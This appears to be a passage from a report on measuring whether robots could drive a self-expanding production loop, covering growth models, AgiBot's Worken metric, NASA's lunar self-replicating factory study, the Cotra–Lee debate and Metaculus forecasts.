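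Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, the cost of a product halves with every one to five doublings of total production. If the cost of robots halves after every three doublings and the doubling time starts at a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

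That is too fast, because a fixed construction delay matters more as everything else speeds up. If the two-good economy needed only a tenth as many machines for everything, it could grow at a rate of about 6 a year with no delays, but only 2.1 with a half-year delay. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that factories or power plants might not get cheaper as quickly as robots do.

Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts. They reason that small things are quicker to build, and they use biology to estimate a limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that machines could reach. This stage is much more speculative than the robot factories, because nobody has built a machine that can do what a fruit fly does, let alone one that could rebuild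 a modern economy.

### Tasks that people still have to do

A few tasks might stay manual. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to that one. He expects that by then someone would have automated the last task too.

His reply depends on whether those people can do the remaining task. If production needs tasks in fixed proportions, the limit is:

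maximum growth in output = share of workers who can do the manual tasks / share of work that is manual

| Work that stays manual | Everyone can do it | A quarter of workers can do it | Only the people who do it now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 times | 25 times | no growth |
| 5% | 20 times | 5 times | no growth |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.25 times | no growth |

The last column describes the first months, before anyone has retrained. Tasks such as winding large transformer coils or installing chipmaking equipment take years to learn, so an automated economy could be short of a few thousand specialists while millions of other people had no work. Training would gradually move the economy towards the column on the left.

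Supervising robots is also a manual task. The slower robot in the payback example does the work of 0.8 people and needs a little under 11 hours of attention a week. One full-time supervisor could look after almost four such robots, which together do the work of three people. If every worker became a supervisor, output could triple and would then stop growing.

Many economists think bottlenecks like these will matter for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into many essential tasks, so that unlimited output in one can't make up for too little in another. They call the slow tasks weak links. They find that almost all productivity growth in American business since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after that year. Growth came from moving work from people, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines, whose productivity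 rises at least five percentage points a year faster.

In a projection of this process, AI speeds up both production and research, and growth accelerates for at least 75 years, eventually reaching 5% a year or more. But by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19% higher.

Jones and Tonetti also compare two long-run outcomes. If everything is eventually automated, growth explodes, but if a small set of tasks always needs people, growth falls back to the slow rate at which people themselves become more productive. Output per person looks very similar in both cases for the next 75 years.

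Jones and Tonetti don't deny that full automation would lead to explosive growth. They disagree with Binder mostly about the path to it. They assume automation continues roughly as it has since 1950, while Binder asks what would happen once it was complete. A sudden advance in AI that automated most physical work within a few years would fall outside the history they used. They also warn that their figures are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated.

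Binder counts physical output, such as steel and machines, while Jones and Tonetti count the value of all output, including services. If people still did the babysitting and singing, those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods and make up more of the economy's value. Steel output could then double every year or two while measured economic growth remained much slower.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines growth as explosive when the world's yearly output is more than 30% above its previous peak. Binder's growth rate of 0.56 a year would mean output growing about 75% in a year, while the 0.23 he gets after allowing for delays and consumption would mean 26%. The review concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because economists have to apply their models far outside the conditions in which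 those models have worked.

Binder's method avoids some of this problem because it uses the inputs of real industries. But Leontief's successful steel forecast was for five years ahead, in an economy that still had human workers. Binder applies the tables to an economy in which the machinery industry's share of output is 16 times as large and no humans work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also objects that research is becoming much less productive, so each new idea takes more effort to find. This weakens forecasts in which AI research keeps speeding itself up. It doesn't affect Binder's first calculation, which assumes no new technology beyond what it takes to replace workers. It is a bigger problem for Davidson and Hadshar's later stages, in which growth accelerates only if robots keep getting easier to make.

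## How to measure whether robots are expanding their own production

Binder's growth rates describe an economy in which robots already do every job. A useful sign of a feedback loop would have to appear much earlier, while people still do most of the work. Robot makers and statistical agencies publish many numbers that might help detect one, but those that are easiest to collect are the least useful for this purpose.

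| Measure | What it captures | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots shipped | Output of robot factories | Whether the robots work |
| Hours run | Whether they work | Speed, mistakes and human help |
| Useful work done | How much they get done | What the work is for |
| Robots' share of work in capital-goods industries | Whether the work could lead to more robots | Whether output grows |
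| Closure | What people and outside suppliers must still provide | Speed |
| Doubling time of the whole system | Speed | What caused the growth |

### Robots shipped and hours run

By the time AgiBot built its 15,000th robot, it had livestreamed about 100 hours of factory work, according to The Robot Report. Its robots have presumably worked many more hours off camera, but outsiders can check how many robots the company has built far more easily than how much work they have done.

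Shipments can also fall while the robots' total output stays the same or rises. If a new model works twice as fast as the old one, customers need half as many for the same job.

Running hours are better evidence, but slower robots log more of them for the same work. If ZhaoFeng's robots had taken twice as long over each part, they would have logged 2,000 hours instead of 1,000 for the same 60,000 parts. The hours also mean little unless the company separates the time a robot spends working by itself from the time it is merely switched on.

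### AgiBot's Worken

AgiBot's proposed measure, Worken, tries to fix both problems. The name combines "work" with "token", the unit in which AI companies count the text their models process. AGIBOT (2026) defines it as:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output ratio

Only robots doing real tasks count as active, so robots in storage don't count. The hours exclude time when a robot is on but not working autonomously. To calculate the output ratio, the company compares the robot's acceptable work with a benchmark for the task, such as what a person completes under established operating standards.

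Suppose 100 robots each work autonomously for 16 hours a day at an output ratio of 0.4. They do 100 × 16 × 0.4 = 640 effective hours of work a day, as much as 80 people on eight-hour shifts. A company that published only shipments or only hours would report 100 robots or 1,600 hours.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark, which the robot's maker can choose. If the robots take 37.5 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes 15, the ratio is 0.4. If the benchmark is instead the factory's official standard, which allows a worker 30 seconds including walking and short waits, the ratio is 0.8 and the same robots do 1,280 effective hours a day.

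Some jobs have no obvious benchmark. AgiBot's demonstrations in its Shanghai showroom include security patrols and guiding visitors, according to China Daily's *China's robots have officially clocked in for real work* (2026). A robot that walks a guard's route at the guard's speed could score 1, even if it couldn't do anything about an intruder.

Worken also doesn't subtract the time operators spend supervising robots, though time when a person steers a robot shouldn't count as autonomous. AgiBot's theme park has one operator for every three robots. At that ratio, 100 robots working 16 hours need 533 operator-hours a day, so the net gain is about 107 hours rather than 640. With one operator for every ten robots, the net gain would be 480 hours.

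Multiplying averages can mislead too. Suppose half of the 100 robots work 20 hours a day at a ratio of 0.2, and the other half work 12 hours at 0.6. The averages are still 16 hours and 0.4, which multiply out to 640 effective hours a day for the fleet, but the robots actually do 560. A company can get the right total by calculating each robot's effective hours and adding them up.

The formula's biggest gap for measuring the feedback loop is that it treats all work alike, so an hour of serving coffee counts as much as an hour of building transformers. If AgiBot moved 100 robots from coffee shops to a transformer factory, its Worken would probably fall because the new job is harder, even though the robots would now add to the supply of capital goods.

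AgiBot calls Worken an evolving framework and suggests comparing the work a robot does with its total lifetime cost. AgiBot could close most of the framework's gaps by letting an independent body set the benchmarks, subtracting the work of supervising the robot, and reporting results by customer industry.

### Robots' share of the work that makes capital goods

With net effective hours for each industry, anyone could calculate how much of the work robots do where it matters:

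robots' share = net effective robot hours / (net effective robot hours + human hours)

The relevant industries are those that make robots and their parts, machine tools, chips, servers and power equipment, along with the mines, metalworks and construction firms that supply them. Suppose a country's transformer makers employ 50,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. If they add 1,000 robots that each do 3,000 net effective hours a year, the robots do 2.9% of the work.

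Older machines make the share hard to define. A welding arm does work that people once did by hand, but so does a stamping press, and if both count, machines already do nearly everything. A practical answer is to count only the work that robots of any shape have taken over since a chosen year, such as 2025.

The share can also rise without any growth in production. If the transformer makers replaced 10,000 workers with robots and built the same number of transformers, the robots' share would jump but the queue would stay the same length. The share would also rise if a company closed its most labour-intensive workshop and bought those parts abroad.

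### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

A factory where robots do most of the work may still depend on outside suppliers for a few essential parts. Closure, or how far a production system can supply itself, is a prominent idea in a NASA study of a factory on the Moon.

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California. The proceedings are Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One of the study's teams designed an automated, reprogrammable factory that could build copies of itself. Its section on *Feasibility* describes how the factory would grow from a 100-ton "seed", about the payload of four Apollo missions:

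1. The seed lands, and mobile robots set up a small solar array and a network of radio beacons.
2. Mining robots level the ground, and paving robots lay a platform about 120 metres across.
3. The robots assemble the factory on the platform and roof it with solar cells. Unpacking takes one working year.
4. Mining robots bring in lunar soil, and a chemical plant extracts the elements the factory needs.
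5. One part of the factory turns these into parts, and another assembles the parts into machines.
6. Each year the factory makes 100 tons of its own components, enough for another seed.

If every seed builds one copy a year, there are 512 seeds after ten working years, and they can make 51,200 tons of products a year. The team also calculated a faster case in which all the machines cooperate on each new copy, so that new machines start helping sooner. That gives 12,367 seeds and about 1.2 million tons a year.

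*Feasibility* gives the faster result as growth to a million tons in "just 10 years", but its table lists those ten working years as 20 calendar years. The factory presumably works only half the time because it runs on sunlight and a lunar night lasts about two weeks.

The team chose the one-year copying time as a trial value before estimating the machinery. It then estimated that a seed able to copy itself in a year would have a mass of 63 to 146 tons, so 100 tons was plausible. The team calls these numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

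Full closure means the factory can handle all its own materials, generate all its own energy and control all its own work. If people on Earth steer the robots, the factory lacks information closure. AgiBot's theme-park robots also lack it, because they need operators.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", includes microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Similar parts, such as chips and precision gearboxes, could hold back robot makers today.

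With a missing share of only 4%, the 512 seeds would still need about 2,050 tons of vitamin parts from Earth every year, more than 20 times the weight of the original seed. If Earth sent only 1,000 tons a year, the factories could build less than half of what they were designed for.

The study measures the missing share by weight, which makes sense when every kilogram has to travel by rocket but much less sense on Earth. A robot maker that produces 96% of a 60-kilogram robot by weight might buy only 2.4 kilograms of parts, but if those are the chips, bearings and force sensors, its suppliers still limit how many robots it can build. Price or hours of labour would be a better measure.

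The team also asked whether a factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A robot company that made its own gearboxes might still fail if it made nine for every ten it needed.

Each gap that engineers fill can open new ones, because the machine that makes the missing part has parts of its own. Suppose every part in the design requires an average of half a new part in the machines that make it. A factory with 1,000 parts then needs 500 more, which need another 250, and the total approaches 2,000. At 0.9 new parts the total is 10,000, and at one or more it never stops growing. (Real machines share many parts, which keeps the average down.)

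The team proposed testing these ideas on Earth in four phases:

| Phase | What the machines start with | What they must make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Finished parts | A copy of the robot, which then makes its own copy |
| B | More finished parts | Copies and other useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Copies, products and the machines that make the parts |
| D | Ore and soil | All of the above, plus the machines that refine the materials |

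The team called the second copy in Phase A the "Fertility Test" because it shows that the first copy can reproduce too. Fanuc's arms, which assemble other arms, come fairly close to Phase A, though the work takes a whole line of different machines, which people still design and repair. A humanoid that assembled another humanoid from a kit would be only at the start of Phase A, because nearly all the labour in a robot goes into making the parts.

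Closure also depends on the boundary chosen. *Feasibility* points out that the Earth's industrial economy, including its people, can already make all its own machines. China can make a larger share of a robot than any single Chinese company can. The smallest machine economy that could sustain itself was unknown in 1980, and a later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, still treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue. A closure figure therefore means little unless it specifies the boundary and counts the people inside it as a required input.

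### Cotra's self-sufficient AI and Lee's doubts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, has proposed a milestone that covers AI systems and everything that produces them. In a January 2026 essay, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems and robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. The definition requires companies to have already put the robots to work, so robots that could run a power plant don't count if people still run it.

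Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They explain their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk.

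Lee's doubts come partly from watching simpler robots. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, which makes small wheeled robots that deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because they are expensive to maintain and each delivery makes little profit.

Lee thinks humanoids have two harder problems. Their hands can't match human touch and precision, and they break down too often. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however cheap it is to make. After someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion reliable robots.

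Cotra replies that companies already make thousands of humanoids and that their "brains" are probably a bigger limit than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make existing designs much more useful. ZhaoFeng's robots, which learned to hold parts steadily through practice, fit her view, while Figure 02's overheating forearm fits Lee's.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip plants if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on this knowledge because it is so valuable, and later systems to work out the rest by experiment. The slow improvement in Samsung's chip yields supports Lee's view that such knowledge is hard to acquire, but we can't infer from it how fast a much more capable AI could learn it.

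Each of them named things to watch over the next two or three years:

| | Cotra | Lee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot bodies | How fast robotic hands improve | Cost and ease of repair |
| Number of humanoids | How fast production grows | A rapid rise would suggest he is wrong |
| Robot software | Whether general-purpose models keep improving | What humanoids can do |
| Automation of industry | How many tasks in chipmaking and power pass to any kind of robot | Whether humanoids take a growing share of jobs |

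The last row matters most for measurement. Lee expects companies to build specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. He thinks only a robot that can step into that person's place would end the need for them. Cotra would count progress by any kind of machine, though she accepts that the final tasks may need humanoids or something stranger, such as tiny machines based on biology.

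Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee doesn't object. Cotra suggests the number might fall to thousands with robots doing most of the work, while Lee thinks many more people would have to be on hand because mines, forests and cable networks are spread so widely. The count would be more useful than the date when it reaches zero, because researchers could track it every year.

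In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes judging an industry by imagining that all its people disappear. Its machines reach "adequacy" when they could produce anything at all alone, which they couldn't in any major industry today. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people.

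No one can run that experiment, but factories do something similar on a small scale when they operate without staff, as a Fanuc factory reportedly has for weeks. The length of an unattended run is easy to record and hard to fake, but it overstates independence because the factory uses parts that people made and delivered beforehand.

### A labour-only test

Closure doesn't measure speed, and total robot production doesn't separate robots' work from people's, so the test below combines the two measures. The arithmetic is original to this report, and all its inputs are assumptions.

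Suppose 100 robots each do 3,000 effective hours of work a year, or 300,000 hours in total. They spend 10% of those hours, or 30,000, making robots and everything in their supply chain. If a new robot takes 1,000 hours of labour, from mine to final assembly, that is enough for 30 new robots. Over the same year 20 of the original robots wear out, so the fleet grows by 10%, to 110.

As a formula:

growth from robots' own labour = (share of robot hours spent on making robots and their supply chain × effective hours per robot) ÷ total labour hours per new robot − yearly retirement rate

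With the numbers above, it is 0.10 × 3,000 ÷ 1,000 − 0.20 = 0.10 a year, and the fleet doubles in about seven years. Other inputs give very different results:

| Case | Share of hours | Effective hours | Labour per new robot | Retirement | Growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 20% | 10% |
| Half the share | 5% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 20% | −5% |
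| Slower robot, after supervision | 10% | 1,100 | 1,000 hours | 20% | −9% |
| Expensive robot | 10% | 3,000 | 4,000 hours | 20% | −12.5% |
| Half of all robot work | 50% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 20% | 130% |

The 3,000 hours are hard to reach, because a robot with an output ratio of 0.4 would have to run for 7,500 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The third row uses the slower robot from the payback example, which works 80 hours a week at the same ratio and needs almost 11 hours of supervision. ZhaoFeng's robots worked an average of about 67 hours each in a year, or 27 effective hours. If they had spent all of that time making robots, they would have replaced less than 3% of themselves.

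Labour per robot is the hardest input to find data on, but the robot's price gives a rough estimate. If 60% of the price goes to pay workers across the supply chain, at $30 an hour, a $50,000 robot takes 1,000 hours of labour and a $200,000 robot takes 4,000. Lower wages would mean more hours for the same price.

The retirement rate accounts for Lee's worry about repairs. If robots lasted only six months, the rate would be 200% a year, and two-thirds of all robot work would have to go into replacing them before the fleet could grow.

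The number of robots can grow even when the result is negative, because people make robots too. Suppose the fleet in the example has 100,000 robots and people add 50 million hours a year to robot production, enough to make another 50,000. The fleet grows 60% in the first year, 41% in the second and 32% in the third. If people's hours stay the same, growth slows towards the 10% that the robots can sustain on their own. A robot company could show investors the growth in any of those three years as evidence of a loop, although human work produced most of the net growth in each.

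The test is generous because it assumes that machines, materials and power are always available. The growth rate of 1.3 a year in the last row is far above the von Neumann growth rate of 0.79 that Binder calculates for an economy running round the clock. The fleet would run short of equipment long before it grew that fast. The test also assumes that a robot can do any of the work, including winding transformers and repairing lithography machines.

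To measure the whole system, one would need to do the same for chips, power equipment and factories, then look at the slowest. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, according to Denain and Rivière, but if the output of electrical transformers doubled every seven years, the whole system would soon grow only that fast. Even a short doubling time doesn't prove that robots are expanding their own production, as wartime tank production shows. For that, human hours also have to grow much more slowly than output.

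### What the data would have to include

Much of the necessary information exists, but the parts about robots' work mostly sit in company records.

| Data needed | Who has it now | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous hours and interventions | Robot makers and their customers | Rarely published |
| Time people spend supervising | Customers | Rarely published |
| A trained person's rate at the same task | Customers | No independent benchmark |
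| Robots installed, by industry | IFR | Counts machines, not their work |
| Human hours worked, by industry | Labour statistics agencies | Can leave out subcontractors |
| What each industry buys from others | Input-output tables | Full American detail only every five years |
| Robots scrapped | Owners | IFR estimates it from an assumed working life |

IFR's figures show why the last row matters. They imply that about 190,000 industrial robots dropped out of use in 2025. That is 4% of those in use at the start of the year, a fifth of the retirement rate in the labour-only test. But IFR calculates the stock from an assumed robot lifespan, so the 4% reflects that assumption as well as how many robots factories retired. Humanoids are also likely to go out of date much sooner than welding arms.

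The input-output tables could give the total labour that goes into making a robot, but the latest full American set, for 2017, predates nearly all humanoid production. The annual tables have fewer industries and combine robots with many other kinds of machinery. Full sets are five years apart, so a production loop that doubles every year could double five times between them.

Hours worked can mislead when production moves between firms, as the official figures for industrial construction did by leaving out subcontractors.

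Statistical agencies could do much to fill the largest gap in the data by adding two questions to the surveys that already ask firms about workers' hours and spending on equipment. They could ask how many hours the firm's robots worked without help and how many hours people spent looking after them.

### The forecasting questions

Alongside their April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière announced a set of forecasting questions about robots on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events and the site combines their estimates. Metaculus lists ten questions in the series. The table gives the community's estimates in mid-October from Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a page that lists one member's questions:

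| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
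| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.3 | 15 |
| Will robots spread widely in American homes before 2033? | 3.7 criteria met | 18 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
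| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |

Most of the questions have few forecasters, so a handful of new ones can quickly shift an estimate. For example, an earlier copy of the computer question, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, had 19 forecasters and an estimate of August 2030, six months later than the October estimate.

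The house question is the most relevant to the feedback loop. Building a house combines several trades on a changing site, so a robot that could do it alone could probably help build factories too. Assembling a computer is closer to the server work that Foxconn is trying to automate, but a computer's parts are standard, which forecasters list among the reasons to expect an earlier date.

All three building questions are about what a robot can do, not how many hours robots work or what they cost. The $500 billion project would show that investors or a government believed in robots. It might well speed up production, but the money would come from outside the loop. None of the ten questions covers the share of robot-making work that robots will do.

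Two other Metaculus questions cover prices and jobs. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance to a robot that learns tasks from video and costs under $20,000. That price might not include installation and supervision. *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* compares American employment in those jobs with 2025. Employment could fall because robots replaced people, because demand dropped, or both, so a fall wouldn't show whether capacity had grown.

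A better question for this purpose would be when robots will first do 10% of the labour needed to make a new robot, including its suppliers' labour, with an independent auditor checking the hours. A second question could use the same measure for a large transformer.

### Signs of a loop and false alarms

The strongest confirmation would come from comparing labour records for the whole supply chain with the robots' own work logs. Suppose the output of robots rises 40% in a year while human hours across the supply chain rise only 10%. Human labour per robot has then fallen by 21%, say from 1,000 hours to about 786. If the robots logged about 214 net effective hours of that work for each new robot, they probably explain the saving. If they logged only 30, then new moulds, simpler designs or other machines account for most of it.

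Several such readings in a row would be much better evidence than one, especially if they came from the slowest industries. A loop should show up as:

- robots' net effective hours rising in gearbox, transformer and chip-equipment factories, and on the sites where new factories go up
- output there rising faster than human hours, with shorter queues for customers
- a positive result on the labour-only test, using audited numbers
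- robot production that keeps growing when outside investment slows, because sales of what robots make pay for more robots

The false alarms are easier to produce, and some have already appeared:

| Reading | Why it could be a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| Shipments double | Buyers may want robots for research, data collection or shows |
| Worken soars | The maker may have changed the benchmark or put robots in shops |
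| A robot factory needs half as many workers | It may be buying finished parts from suppliers |
| A humanoid assembles another humanoid | People may have made and delivered all the parts |
| A robot maker produces 95% of its robot | The rest may be the chips and gears that limit output |
| Warehouse or factory jobs disappear | Robots may be replacing people without adding capacity |

In a separate assessment of robot abilities, Epoch AI finds that the jobs robots do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are the simpler ones where purpose-built systems already work well. This is another reason to be careful with early totals, because growth in those jobs could continue for years without showing whether robots can take over the difficult steps in making capital goods.

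Humanoid sales could also stay flat while a loop starts, if Cotra is right that specialised machines could take over much of the production chain. Measuring human hours per transformer, gearbox or robot would still detect the change.
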